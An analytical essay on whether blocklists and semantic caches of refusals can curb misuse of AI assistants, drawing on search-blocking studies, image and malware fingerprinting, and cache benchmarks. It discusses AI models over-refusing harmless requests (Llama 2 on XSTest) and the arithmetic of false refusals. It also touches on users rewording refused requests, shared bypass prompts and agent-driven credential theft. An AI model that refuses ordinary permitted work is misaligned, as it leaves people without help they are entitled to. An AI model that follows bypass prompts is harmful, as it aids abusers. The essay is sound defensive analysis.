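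### Harmful work in ordinary steps

Suppose a fraudster sets up a fake law firm and asks an AI assistant for an "About us" page, a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, a Spanish translation of the reminder and a spreadsheet formula to track who has paid. A real law firm could send all four requests. The harm comes from how he uses the answers, and the requests contain no sign of it.

If a million people send the same request for an invoice reminder and 100 of them are fraudsters, putting it on a blocklist would wrongly refuse 999,900 people to stop those 100. A semantic cache would be worse, because it would also refuse people who worded the request differently. An input classifier that reads one message at a time, or a model that sees only that message, could not distinguish the fraudsters from the other senders either.

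Google's cases fit this pattern. Google writes that offenders' most common use of AI, for research and troubleshooting, "mirrors that of standard users". Its 2025 study describes a hacking group that got Gemini to write a short script for converting data from one format to another, which is a routine task. Gemini declined when the group asked for the same code in a different programming language. Honest programmers send both requests, so storing that refusal would mostly have inconvenienced them.

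Most such messages are clear on their own. In a check of 100 WildChat conversations, *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* found that only 10 of 171 security and privacy requests depended on earlier messages for their meaning. But a message can be clear without revealing its purpose, and comparing it with earlier messages helps only if they reveal that purpose. Google recognised offenders by signals from outside the text, and it usually disables their accounts, which works whatever they ask next.

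A blocklist can match even less when attackers use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from Google's September report in which an attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses and handled errors themselves. In such a set-up, the attacker writes only a small part of the text that reaches the model. The rest would come from the agents' notes and scan results, which differ for every target. Google says it has not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

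### Whether rare requests are more dangerous

There are good reasons to expect rare requests to be more dangerous, which would make a list's severity-weighted coverage lower than its plain coverage. Far more people want an explicit story than want to attack a power station, so requests for help with the worst crimes should be few. Serious crimes also often have a particular victim, whose name or computer system makes the request unique.

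But most rare requests are not dangerous. In the log of twenty invented requests, the fake restaurant review was as rare as the forged bank email. A rare wording can also express a common purpose, as the three rewordings in that log do, and rewording a request doesn't make it more harmful.

Some common requests may be very dangerous. A bypass prompt that works can be added before any request, so it can do as much harm as the worst request it is used with. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective bypass prompts spread further because users share them. They found five that succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Searches for child sexual abuse material may also be both common and very dangerous. Scams cause less harm per victim than a terrorist attack, but they are so common that their total harm could be greater.

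The table shows the share of WildChat messages, from users and the model combined, that OpenAI's tool put in each category. The last column shows how many times as harmful as the average sexual message the average message in that category would have to be for the two categories to do equal total harm.

| Category | Share of messages | Severity needed to equal sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 5.93% | 1 |
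| Violence | 0.79% | 7.5 |
| Harassment | 0.70% | 8.5 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 42 |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | about 120 |

A factor of 120 is conceivable for self-harm, since a bad answer could contribute to a death, whereas most explicit stories probably harm nobody. If so, a list covering every sexual message would have high coverage but prevent little harm. But severity varies widely within a category. "Violence" could include a scene from a crime novel and a real threat, and sexual content includes some of the most harmful material.

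The table also leaves out the model's own refusals. The earlier worked example assumed that the model was less reliable at refusing dangerous requests, but verdicts on self-harm were stable in Larsen's repeated tests of small models, which is evidence against that assumption. If developers put most of their effort into the most serious subjects, models may reliably refuse even rare dangerous requests.

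No published dataset seems to record both how often real harmful requests occur and how severe they are. Chat logs provide counts but no measure of harm, test sets such as *SciHazard* grade severity on questions the researchers chose, and threat reports describe serious cases without saying how common they are. An AI company could collect both from its own logs by grading a random sample of harmful requests for severity, then counting how many other users sent each request in the same words and how many sent one with the same purpose. It would need to draw the sample from all traffic, because a sample of flagged messages would again contain mostly sexual writing.

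## Blocklists in use for searches and files

AI companies do not seem to have published how misuse changed after they blocklisted particular requests. Google and Microsoft have blocked searches for child sexual abuse material on a large scale since 2013, and several studies have measured what users searched for afterwards. Internet companies also keep lists of known illegal images, and antivirus companies do the same for known malware. How well those lists work depends on whether people copy existing harmful material or make new material.

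### The search blocks of 2013

In November 2013, Google announced that it had cleaned up the results for more than 100,000 search terms, as Hui reported in *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results* (2013). It also put warnings above the results for more than 13,000 queries, and Microsoft made similar changes to Bing. The changes began in Britain and other English-speaking countries, and Google planned to extend its own to more than 150 languages. According to ITPro's *Google and Microsoft search blocks won't halt spread of online child abuse*, Bing had since July shown warnings to users in Britain who entered terms that a law-enforcement agency had blacklisted.

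Google's list was ten times as long as the largest blocklists that Amazon and Microsoft now offer their AI customers, and its entries were short search terms, not whole sentences.

Users still got a results page, but without links to illegal material. Google and Microsoft also removed such material from their indexes, so even users whose wording was not on the list could find less of it. A blocklist in front of an AI model leaves the model unchanged, so the model may still answer the same request if it is worded differently.

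Some experts doubted that the blocks would achieve much. Jim Gamble, a former head of Britain's Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre, told Hui that offenders exchange images on peer-to-peer networks rather than look for them on Google. Christian Berg, whose company makes software for tracing such images, told ITPro that blocking would deter some of the curious and drive criminals elsewhere.

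### A 67% fall in searches

Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, measured whether people searched less for abuse material after the blocks. He entered several high-volume terms from a list he had made in 2009 into tools from Google and the Russian search engine Yandex that suggest related queries, then entered the suggestions in turn. He kept a term only if at least 75% of its related queries concerned abuse material, which removed words that also have a common innocent meaning. This left 72 terms, all in English. For comparison, he compiled 100 terms that people use to find legal adult pornography.

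Steel made the main measurement with Google Trends, which gives relative search volumes rather than counts. He put all the terms on a common scale and averaged them for each month from January 2011 to August 2014. Searches for abuse material fell by 67%, starting in July 2013, while adult searches held steady. A general decline in sexual searches on Google would have shown up in both groups of terms.

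Yandex served as a second comparison because it had not introduced similar blocks. In its figures, which start in August 2012, searches for abuse material neither fell nor rose after July 2013. If interest had faded everywhere, searches on Yandex should have fallen too, and if Google's users had moved to Yandex, searches there should have risen. American users already searched Yandex for abuse material in disproportionate numbers. Steel infers that they had found Yandex before the blocks, and concludes that the companies' efforts had a rapid and significant effect.

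### Other explanations for the fall

The drop in searches fits the timing of the publicity better than that of Google's list. Searches began to fall in July 2013, the month the British prime minister made international news by calling on both companies to act. Google did not announce its filters until November, when it said it had put more than 200 people to work on the problem in the previous three months. Steel dates the companies' controls to mid-2013, so Google may have switched some of them on before announcing them. The filtering, warnings and headlines came too close together for the study to separate their effects.

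Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, which newspapers began to publish in June 2013, may also have contributed by making people nervous about typing illegal searches into American search engines. Neither comparison rules this out, because adult pornography is legal and Yandex is Russian.

A more basic problem is that the study tracked only 72 frequent terms. Steel seems to have compiled the list in 2014, so it could include a new wording that had become popular by then, but it would miss users who each switched to a rare wording of their own. If w is the share of the missing searches that continued in words outside the list, then

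real fall = 67% × (1 − w)

The rewording term in the earlier formula for prevented misuse also includes people who get the material from another service, so this w covers only part of it. If people reworded 30% of the missing searches, the real fall was 47%, and if they reworded half, it was about 34%. The 67% average also appears to count each search term equally, however many people used it, so total searches may have fallen by more or less than that.

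About 20% of the most popular terms in these searches in 2014 had not been among the most popular in 2009, which Steel takes as a sign of a rapidly changing language. Some of the older terms had been losing popularity for years before the blocks, and new ones appeared as offenders moved to new websites. For a blocklist, this change is slow, and staff could easily keep up with it. The rarer terms probably change faster, but nobody tracked them.

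Steel also says that his data cannot distinguish people who stopped searching from people who moved to peer-to-peer software or anonymous networks. Gamble and Berg had predicted that move, and a comparison with another search engine can't test whether it happened.

### Google's test of a new warning

Google still shows a warning above the results for such searches, in 21 regions with a combined population of 2.8 billion. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, explain that Google now relies mainly on classifiers to decide when to show it, with keyword lists as a supplement. The classifiers look for queries that combine sexually explicit content with a reference to a child, so they can catch wordings that nobody has listed.

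From August 2024 to January 2025, an average of 20 million queries a month triggered the warning. Some were false positives from people following a news story, and others may have come from victims or worried relatives. A needless warning barely hinders these users because they can scroll past it to news and educational pages. A refusal would leave them with nothing, so an operator can justify a warning on weaker evidence than a refusal would require.

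In February 2025, Google changed the text of its warning in some countries. The old text was mainly about where to report illegal material, while the new text stressed the consequences of searching for it and offered confidential help. Umbach and colleagues measured the effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. As an invented example, if the share of users who search again falls from 40% to 35% where the warning changed and from 40% to 39% where it did not, the estimated effect is a reduction of 5 − 1 = 4 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new text.

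The researchers sampled search sessions from January to May 2025 that included at least one search for abuse material. Of these, 696,653 came from nine countries that got the new text, and 371,673 came from five European countries where Google filters the results but shows no warning. The new text reduced the share of sessions in which the user made another such search by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). Among European countries alone, the reduction was 5.6 points. A third comparison, between users of different languages in the same countries, failed because the two groups' trends were already diverging before the change.

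In March 2025, news of a former politician's arrest in Denmark, one of the five comparison countries, distorted the measurement for about two weeks. Many Danes searched Google about it, and the classifiers probably misclassified their searches as attempts to find abuse material. Most would have searched once and stopped, which made the comparison group seem less likely to keep searching and hid part of the new warning's effect.

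The 3.8-point difference is between two warnings, so it doesn't show what the warning achieves compared with none, or what the filtering achieves. It is still better evidence than Steel's that some people stop, because a classifier can recognise many rewordings that a list of 72 terms would miss. But a user whose reworded search got past the classifier would count as having stopped, as would a user who closed Google and opened an anonymous browser. Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that some searches escape the classifiers and that users may have gone elsewhere. They also followed each user for only one session, so they can't say whether anybody came back the next day.

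### The warning on Pornhub

The pornography site Pornhub checks searches against a list of more than 28,000 banned terms in several languages, which its owner, Aylo, constantly updates, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*. In Britain, searching for a banned term has triggered a warning since February 2021. In March 2022, the foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse material from the internet, added a chatbot that refers users to a helpline.

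Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied 2,178,513 sessions from May 2022 to April 2023 in which the user got at least one warning. In almost 82% of them, the user got only one. Most people stayed after the warning and watched legal videos. In 5,637 sessions, fewer than 0.3%, the user kept triggering warnings.

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, says that in 82% of the sessions, one message was enough to stop the searches for illegal images in that session. The figure doesn't establish this, because some of those users would have made only one such search anyway. The data can't show how many, because they start in July 2021, five months after the warning was introduced. One person can also have several sessions. A session depends on a small file in the user's browser, so somebody who deletes the file, browses privately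 or uses another device starts a new session with a clean record.

The count also includes only searches with banned terms, so a user who switched to wording outside the list would appear to have stopped. Aylo gave the researchers the exact text of every search in these sessions, but the evaluation doesn't count near-synonyms in the searches that followed a warning. Such a count would be the most direct evidence yet on rewording.

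Some of the banned terms are ambiguous, as Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the 82% probably never wanted illegal material. One user told the chatbot that he had typed a word by accident, and others insisted that they had done nothing wrong. Several people rang the helpline in a panic that the police were coming, and others asked how to get rid of the warning.

The evaluation also compares the same month in three years, during which Aylo changed what users saw.

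| Month | What a banned term triggered | Share of British searches that triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | warning | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | warning with new text, chatbot off for most of the month | 0.088% |

The share was lowest when the chatbot was running. Scanlan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the chatbot, which is plausible, though three separate months are weak evidence. The share was also 13% lower in July 2023 than in July 2021, although the chatbot wasn't running for most of either month, so something else must have reduced it too. The warning itself may have done so as more people learned of it, or regular users may have worked out which words to avoid.

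### Whether blocked users give up or reword

None of these studies counted how many blocked users reworded their searches, but the Pornhub data give a rough idea of how many tried again. About 18% of warned sessions triggered at least one more warning, and these sessions account for roughly 36% of the 2.79 million warnings. The true share of users who tried again could be higher, because the data omit attempts that used unlisted words, or lower, because some sessions lasted for months and some warnings were false alarms.

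Randomised experiments can show more clearly whether a warning changes what people do. Umbach and colleagues describe several in which other researchers built websites that imitated portals for illegal material and showed some visitors a warning. The warnings dissuaded men from entering the sites. For ethical reasons, the sites advertised material that was only just legal, and the samples were modest. Visitors could also simply click past the warning, so they had no reason to reword anything. The experiments therefore support the claim that some people give up, but they do not measure how many of the others would try different wording.

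Fear of the police probably explains part of the effect in all these studies. Searching for abuse material can lead to prison and disgrace, and a warning reminds users that somebody may be watching. A person who asks an AI assistant for a fake doctor's note has much less to fear from a second attempt. Rewording is also more likely to work on an AI model than on a search engine, because search engines have removed much of the illegal material from their results. Users who want something only mildly harmful from an AI assistant are therefore likely to reword more often than these searchers did.

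The searchers may also be less determined than the people who do the most damage. Umbach and colleagues note that Google's warning doesn't reach more skilled users, who look for material on the dark web or in peer-to-peer networks. Some of the government-backed hackers in Google's 2025 study reworded refused requests, while one group gave up.

### Fingerprints of known images

Companies that host pictures and videos compare them with lists of fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes computed from files. With an ordinary fingerprint, changing a single pixel produces an unrelated code, so the list works like an exact blocklist. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many large companies use, divides a picture into a grid and summarises each part, so a resized or recoloured copy still gets a similar code. PhotoDNA is closer to a semantic cache, but it compares how pictures look rather than what they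 mean.

Facebook's *Preventing Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2021) analyses the child abuse material that the company reported in October and November 2020 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. More than 90% of it was the same as, or visually similar to, previously reported material, and copies of six videos made up more than half. By comparison, a list would have needed hundreds of thousands of queries to match half of the traffic in AOL's search log.

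Bursztein, Bright and colleagues (2019) seem to have found the opposite in *Rethinking the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Imagery on the Internet*. They analysed data on 23.4 million reports that NCMEC received between 1998 and September 2017, with fingerprints from 2013 onwards. They found that 84% of the images and 91% of the videos had appeared in only one report, although one image had appeared 491,200 times.

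The two results can be reconciled because Facebook counted every copy, whereas the 84% seems to be a share of different files. In the log of twenty invented requests, wordings that appeared only once made up 73% of the different wordings but only 40% of the requests. If 84% of the different images appeared once and the rest at least twice, the images that appeared once can make up at most 0.84/(0.84 + 2 × 0.16), or 72%, of all the reported images. The real share must be lower because some images appeared thousands of times. The most common image accounts for about 2.4% of the 20.6 million images in the reports, compared with 0.9% for the most popular query in AOL's log.

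The rules for matching also differed. Bursztein and colleagues used ordinary fingerprints because too few of the older reports had PhotoDNA codes. They therefore counted a resized copy of a known picture as new, so 84% overstates how much of the material was new. The Facebook figure is biased the other way, because Facebook scans for known images and so finds copies more easily than new material, and its reports omit whatever it missed. Copies probably made up less than 90% of all such material that users uploaded, though nobody outside the company can say how much less.

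Blocklist entries for images stay useful for a long time. Among images reported more than once, the median time between the first and last reports was 257 days, which Bursztein and colleagues regard as an underestimate. By comparison, a typical small cluster of bypass prompts lasted 42 days.

A high match rate for copies doesn't mean that a list prevents the same share of harm. Meta's *Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it* describes a study of 150 accounts that the company had reported for uploading child abuse material. It estimates that more than 75% of the users did not intend to harm a child and shared the material out of outrage, for example, or as a bad joke. Each copy still harms the child in the picture, as Meta also says. But a fingerprint list can't find a new image, which may show a child whom nobody has identified yet and who may still be in danger.

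The number of reports is a poor measure of harm. While Bursztein and colleagues describe exponential growth in reports, *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) finds linear growth over the past decade, largely because social media gained users. An earlier version of the paper calls the current statistics large overcounts because they treat all such material the same.

### Malware that changes with every copy

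Antivirus companies face malware writers who change their files on purpose. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) states that about 96% of the malware files that its antivirus program detected and blocked appeared only once, on a single computer. A list of exact fingerprints can only catch a file if an earlier copy has been seen, so other methods, such as classifiers or rules about what a program does, must have caught those files. Microsoft used this figure to promote its cloud-based detection. The figure also counts files rather than attacks, so the 4% that recurred may have caused a larger share of the infections.

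Malware authors can automate the changes. In October 2018, Microsoft noticed a campaign it named Dexphot, which changed its files every 20 to 30 minutes on thousands of devices. An analyst who needed an hour to add a fingerprint to the list would have been two or three versions behind. Each version could behave the same, because compressing or encrypting a file changes its fingerprint but not what it does.

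Harmless programs are often unique too. Jonas, Herley and colleagues (2011) found that more than half of all the files on 20.7 million computers appeared on only one of them. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, by Li, Roundy and colleagues, examined program files on 100 million computers over a year and found that 94% were on a single machine. Those files included 80 harmless ones for every malicious one.

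An antivirus program therefore can't block every file it has never seen. Even a good classifier has trouble with such a ratio. If it catches 90% of the malicious singletons and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 8 harmless files for every 9 malicious ones, so nearly half of its alarms are false. An AI service has the same problem with rare requests, because most of them are harmless too.

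### Copied files, new text and generated images

How well a blocklist works depends largely on what people lose by changing the material. Someone who shares a picture wants that particular picture. Cropping or recolouring it may not fool a perceptual fingerprint such as PhotoDNA, and changing it enough to do so may spoil it. Most people who share a video didn't make it and have no other version. Many people therefore share the same file, and once a list can recognise that file, it can match later copies.

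Users who type a harmful request want the answer and will accept any wording that produces it. They write the text themselves, in seconds, and many word it differently without trying to avoid a list. Malware is more like these requests than like pictures, because malware writers need the program to work but don't care about its exact bytes. The 96% figure gives some idea of what can happen to an exact-match list when people can easily vary what they send and have a reason to.

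Some text is passed on unchanged, like a shared picture. People copy bypass prompts word for word because the wording took effort to find and a careless change might stop it working. Lists of requests are most likely to work against these prompts and the fixed prompts inside malware.

Image generators let people make new pictures instead of finding existing ones, and a new picture, like newly written text, won't be on any list. In 2019, Bursztein and colleagues called for software that judges an image by its subject, because PhotoDNA can't recognise abuse images that no reviewer has flagged. Umbach and colleagues write that AI-generated abuse material now floods the web. Facebook's counts end in 2020 and NCMEC's in 2017, before image generators were widely available, so copies may make up a smaller share today.

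Fingerprint lists would still catch as many copies as before. Suppose a company gets 100 illegal uploads a month and its list matches 90 of them. If people then upload another 100 newly generated illegal images, the list still stops the same 90 uploads, but coverage falls from 90% to 45%. When somebody shares a generated image and others pass it on, reviewers can add its fingerprint to the list, and later copies will match. A company that runs an image generator wants to stop the image before it exists. It can check each finished image with a classifier or refuse the request, which is newly written text.

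## Tests of matching by similarity

A semantic cache can sometimes match a newly written request if an earlier one meant much the same thing. Researchers have tested such caches on chat prompts and web searches, mainly to measure how much computation they save. The results also indicate how many rare requests similarity matching can cover and how many wrong matches it makes.

### What a looser threshold gains and costs

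A semantic cache finds the stored request most similar to a new one and returns its answer if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Among the web searches that Cui and colleagues tested, "does cbd show on drug tests" had a similarity of 0.975 to a stored search that differed only in its grammar, while "credit card for very bad credit" scored 0.929 against "credit cards for horrible credit". A human reviewer accepted both matches, but a threshold of 0.97 would exclude the second. A threshold of 0.92 would allow both, along with any wrong matches that score above it.

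In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on 60,000 chat prompts. They compared fixed thresholds with their own system, vCache, which lets the operator set an error budget, meaning the largest acceptable share of requests that get a wrong stored answer. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Rule | Requests answered from the cache | Requests answered wrongly | Share of hits that are wrong |
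|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% | 7% |
| Fixed threshold 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Fixed threshold 0.97 | 67% | 5.2% | 8% |
| vCache, 2% budget | 41% | 0.5% | 1% |
| vCache, 3% budget | 46% | 1.1% | 2% |
| vCache, 5% budget | 54% | 2.0% | 4% |

Lowering the fixed threshold from 0.99 to 0.97 raises the hit rate by 30 percentage points and errors by 2.7 points. The share of hits that are wrong hardly changes, so within this range a stricter threshold reduces errors mostly because the cache answers fewer requests.

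A single similarity threshold works badly because the best threshold differs from entry to entry. On a second set of prompts, in which the model sorts texts into categories, it ranged from 0.71 to 1.0. Correct and incorrect matches had almost the same average similarity (0.84 and 0.85). Those averages cover only the matches that vCache checked with the model, mainly uncertain ones, so the overlap among all matches may be smaller.

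A fixed threshold also becomes less reliable as the store grows, because a new request is more likely to fall near a wrong entry. On web searches, even a threshold of 0.99 gave wrong answers to 1.7% of the first 150,000 requests. An operator who keeps adding refusals could therefore see false refusals rise without changing any setting. Thresholds also don't carry over from one embedding model to another. Gill and colleagues found that the best value was 0.83 for one model and 0.78 for another, while GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache, suggested 0.7.

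vCache learns a separate rule for each entry. Whenever it sends a request to the model, it checks whether the nearest stored answer would have been right, and records the result with the similarity s. It then fits a curve to the entry's records:

chance that the stored answer is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

Here t is the similarity at which the chance is 50%, and γ sets how steeply the chance rises. From this curve vCache takes a cautious estimate α, and asks the model with probability

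1 − δ / (1 − α)

where δ is the error budget. Suppose δ is 1% and α is 95%. The stored answer then has a 5% chance of being wrong, so vCache asks the model 80% of the time and uses the stored answer 20% of the time. The chance of a wrong answer is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. Like the earlier coverage formulas, the guarantee assumes that requests arrive independently from an unchanging distribution. It also assumes that the curve has the right shape.

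### Hit rates within an error budget

Cui and colleagues compared their own method, Surplus, with eight existing ones, including vCache, on five streams of requests. Surplus pools the evidence from all known paraphrases of a request, ranks incoming requests by the risk of a wrong answer, and answers those with the lowest risk from the store until the estimated errors approach the error budget. As a check, it still sends the model a fifth of the requests it could have answered from the store, and counts them as misses.

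The table gives hit rates for a 1% budget. Figures in brackets are the share of hits that were wrong, calculated from the study's average error rates.

| Stream | Requests | Surplus | vCache | Fixed threshold 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 51,037 | 25.5% (2.0%) | 16.4% (0.7%) | 65.6%, over budget |
| Classification prompts | 36,000 | 25.5% (2.5%) | 17.4% (2.9%) | 15.9% |
| Web searches | 120,000 | 6.9% (9.6%) | 3.5% (11.8%) | 23.2%, over budget |
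| Classification prompts, sorted by category | 45,000 | 36.4% (1.8%) | 38.9% (1.0%) | 16.3% |
| Mixed | 27,500 | 9.5% (6.7%) | 7.6% (5.4%) | 0.3% |

The budget limits wrong answers to 1% of all requests rather than of hits, so nearly one in ten of Surplus's hits on web searches could be wrong while the cache stayed within budget. For a store of refusals, the share of hits that are wrong matters more, because it is the share of blocked users who should have got an answer.

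Across the five streams and error budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, Surplus was the only method that never exceeded the budget. vCache exceeded it once. The fixed threshold of 0.97 gave wrong answers for about 5.2% of requests at worst, roughly ten times the 0.5% budget. Another method chose its threshold from the first tenth of each stream and then kept it. When the prompts arrived sorted by category, so that later ones differed from those it had learned on, its error rate reached up to 18 times the budget. Tuning a refusal store on one month's traffic carries a similar risk.

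*MVR-cache* (2026) compares several embeddings per prompt to improve the similarity measure, but keeps vCache's rule for accepting a match. In Cui and colleagues' tests on web searches, this raised vCache's hit rate at a 1% budget only from 3.0% to 3.2%. Surplus reached 6.0% with the same embedding model, so the rule for accepting a match seems to matter more in these tests than the similarity measure.

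In the web-search stream, 30% of requests match no other request even in meaning, so no cache can reuse an answer for them. A paraphrase class is a group of requests that the same answer would satisfy. Only the first request in each class has to be a miss, so 96% of the requests in classes of 20 or more could reuse an earlier answer. Matching by similarity therefore helps most with popular purposes that people express in many ways.

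Singletons don't explain the low hit rates, however. The full set of 150,000 searches that Schroeder and colleagues compiled falls into 54,961 classes. A perfect matcher that started empty would miss once per class, so it could match up to 63% of the searches. Surplus matched 7% because it could not separate right from wrong reliably enough among the other matches. vCache has more trouble with rare requests, because it needs at least four checks of an entry before it reuses the answer. Between 33% and 64% of its decisions on the chat, classification and search streams concerned entries with fewer than four checks.

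### How the test streams were built

The repetition in these streams is partly artificial. Schroeder and colleagues describe their chat prompts in the main text as a random sample of 60,000 real ones, but according to the appendix, they took 3,500 real prompts and had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write between 1 and 23 variants of each. Each prompt therefore appears in about 17 versions on average. The 25% hit rate measures how well a cache recognises machine-written rewordings, not how often people ask for the same thing.

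People wrote the web searches, but the way they were selected favours repetition. The researchers sampled 500,000 searches from the public ORCAS collection, grouped similar ones and kept only the largest groups, which left 150,000 searches. Without this selection, singletons (searches with no similar match) would probably make up more than 30% of the traffic.

GPT-4.1-nano also labelled which searches could share an answer, and the researchers then merged the matching pairs into classes. If search A matches B and B matches C, all three go into the same class, even if A and C need different answers. Cui and colleagues found that these labels were looser than human reviewers' judgements. Some hits counted as correct are therefore probably wrong.

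The choice of judge can affect the hit rate more than the choice of cache. When a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged the chat prompts, Surplus's hit rate at a 1% budget fell to 4.8% and vCache's to 3.0%. When a smaller model judged only whether two web searches had the same intent, Surplus's rate rose to 12.3%.

The mixed stream comes closest to traffic in which most requests have no match. It combines 3,500 unrelated chat prompts with 24,000 classification prompts, according to the appendix, or with web searches, according to the main text. Either way, the stream is built so that any match for one of the 3,500 chat prompts is an error.

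### Precision when repeats are rare

Gill and colleagues ran a simpler test of MeanCache, their cache that runs on the user's own device. They sent 1,000 requests, of which 300 had the same meaning as a stored request and 700 were new. MeanCache wrongly answered 89 of the new requests from the store, compared with 233 for GPTCache. Its precision, the share of hits that were correct, was 72%, compared with 52% for GPTCache. However, MeanCache recognized slightly fewer of the repeats (78%, compared with 85%).

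The researchers had chosen MeanCache's threshold on data in which half of the requests were repeats, and its precision on that data was 92%. Precision fell to 72% in the test partly because a smaller share of the requests were repeats. At the test's error rates, precision would have been 86% if half of the requests had been repeats, and about 3% if only 0.5% had been. A store of refusals should do better than 3%, since most ordinary requests have nothing to do with crime and would not resemble an entry. But precision measured on balanced test data does not apply to a service where harmful requests are rare.

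Follow-up messages cause further errors if a cache ignores the earlier conversation. In a test with 100 new requests, including follow-ups, GPTCache returned 54 wrong answers. MeanCache, which also compares the earlier messages, returned three. GPT-4 wrote all the requests for this test.

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, asked whether models that score well in ordinary matching tests also work well in a cache. They tested nine embedding models on 74,265 pairs of sentences, 45% of which had the same meaning. They lowered the threshold step by step, recorded the precision at each hit rate from 0% to 100%, and averaged the results. Even a perfect matcher can't score 1 on this measure, because once it has served all the true matches, every further hit is wrong. If p is the share of requests with a true match, the highest possible score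 is

p × (1 − ln p)

For p = 0.45, that is 0.81. The best embedding model scored 0.445, although it had scored 0.833 in the ordinary test.

The researchers also tried ten rerankers, which are models that process the new request together with each of the 50 nearest entries and score the pairs again. Only two did better than the average embedding model, and none did better than the best one. One reranker scored 0.748 in the ordinary test and 0.171 in the cache. The ordinary test compares each request only with its assigned partner, whereas a cache returns the highest-scoring of 50 candidates, so one wrong entry with too high a score is enough to cause an error. The scores may be somewhat too low, because Baral and colleagues count a hit as correct only if it returns the assigned partner, even when another stored sentence would have worked equally well.

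### Harmless requests close to harmful ones

All these tests concern ordinary answers, which have to fit the question more closely than refusals do. If a request to forge a doctor's note matches a stored refusal about a forged reference, for example, the user still gets the right response. A store of refusals can therefore use many matches that would be errors in an ordinary cache, and it may correctly refuse even a harmful request that nobody else has sent. A match does damage only if it causes a harmless request to be refused.

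The classification prompts resemble this situation most closely, because they also have only a few possible answers. Many ask for a yes or no answer on whether a product review is friendly, so a match with an unrelated review can still give the right answer by chance. Two such prompts may share most of their wording but need opposite answers, like the requests about the neighbour's door and the householder's own door.

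For *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless requests that look like harmful ones, including questions about where to buy a can of coke, how to gut a fish and how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. They also made 200 harmful counterparts by changing the wording as little as possible. In one pair, "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) becomes "kill a person".

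The set was meant for testing models, and some models of the time refused many of its harmless requests. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6% and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to excessive sensitivity to certain words. An embedding represents the whole sentence, so it is less crude than a word list, but changing one word may change the embedding only slightly. Röttger and colleagues don't report how similar the embeddings of their pairs are, so we can't tell from their results how many of the harmless requests a similarity store would block.

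A cache can also spread the model's mistakes. Llama 2 treated the question about a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs. If a service had stored that refusal, people asking where to buy other soft drinks might have received it too. vCache's guarantee would not prevent this, because it counts a stored answer as correct if it agrees with what the model would say now. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a version of vCache on tasks where the model was right 8% to 38% of the time, and 62% to 92% of the cache's hits were wrong.

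An operator could have a second model confirm each match before the cache returns a refusal. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) notes that this check adds a model call to many requests and makes users wait. In the paper's system, the second model instead approves matches in the background. The check has another drawback for refusals, because a model that can tell whether a stored refusal fits a new request could probably judge the request without the cache.

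### One million requests

Because harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of false matches can produce as many false refusals as correct ones. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. Its store matches 20% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 1,000 harmful requests and 995 harmless ones, so about half of the blocked requests are harmless. These rates are invented. The next table shows how the result changes with the share of harmful requests at the same matching rates.

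| Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 900 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 995 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100 | about 1,000 | 91% |

A store that works acceptably on a site with as much explicit writing as WildChat could be a nuisance in an assistant for office workers.

Loosening the threshold can add many more false refusals than correct ones. If it raised the share of harmful requests matched from 20% to 40%, but also raised the share of harmless ones matched to 1%, the store would block 2,000 harmful requests and 9,950 harmless ones. It would wrongly refuse about nine more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it blocked.

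The model would have refused some of the 1,000 correctly blocked requests anyway. If it refuses 98% of them, as with the most common requests in the earlier worked example, the store prevents only 20 harmful answers. The store also causes up to 995 refusals of harmless requests, or about 50 for each harmful answer prevented, and fewer if the model would have refused some of those requests anyway. This could be reasonable for requests about weapons that kill thousands, but hardly for requests for fake doctor's notes.

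The usual kind of error budget gives no protection here. A budget of 1% allows 10,000 wrong answers per million requests, twice the number of harmful requests in the example, so a cache could get every harmful request wrong and still be within budget. An operator would need separate limits for false refusals and for harmful requests that get an answer.

### Helpful answers served to harmful requests

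A cache that stores every reply can also make the opposite error. Suppose the locked-out householder writes first, and the cache stores the model's advice on opening her own door. When somebody asks about the neighbour's door an hour later, the cache matches the request to hers and returns the same advice without passing the request to the model, which might have refused.

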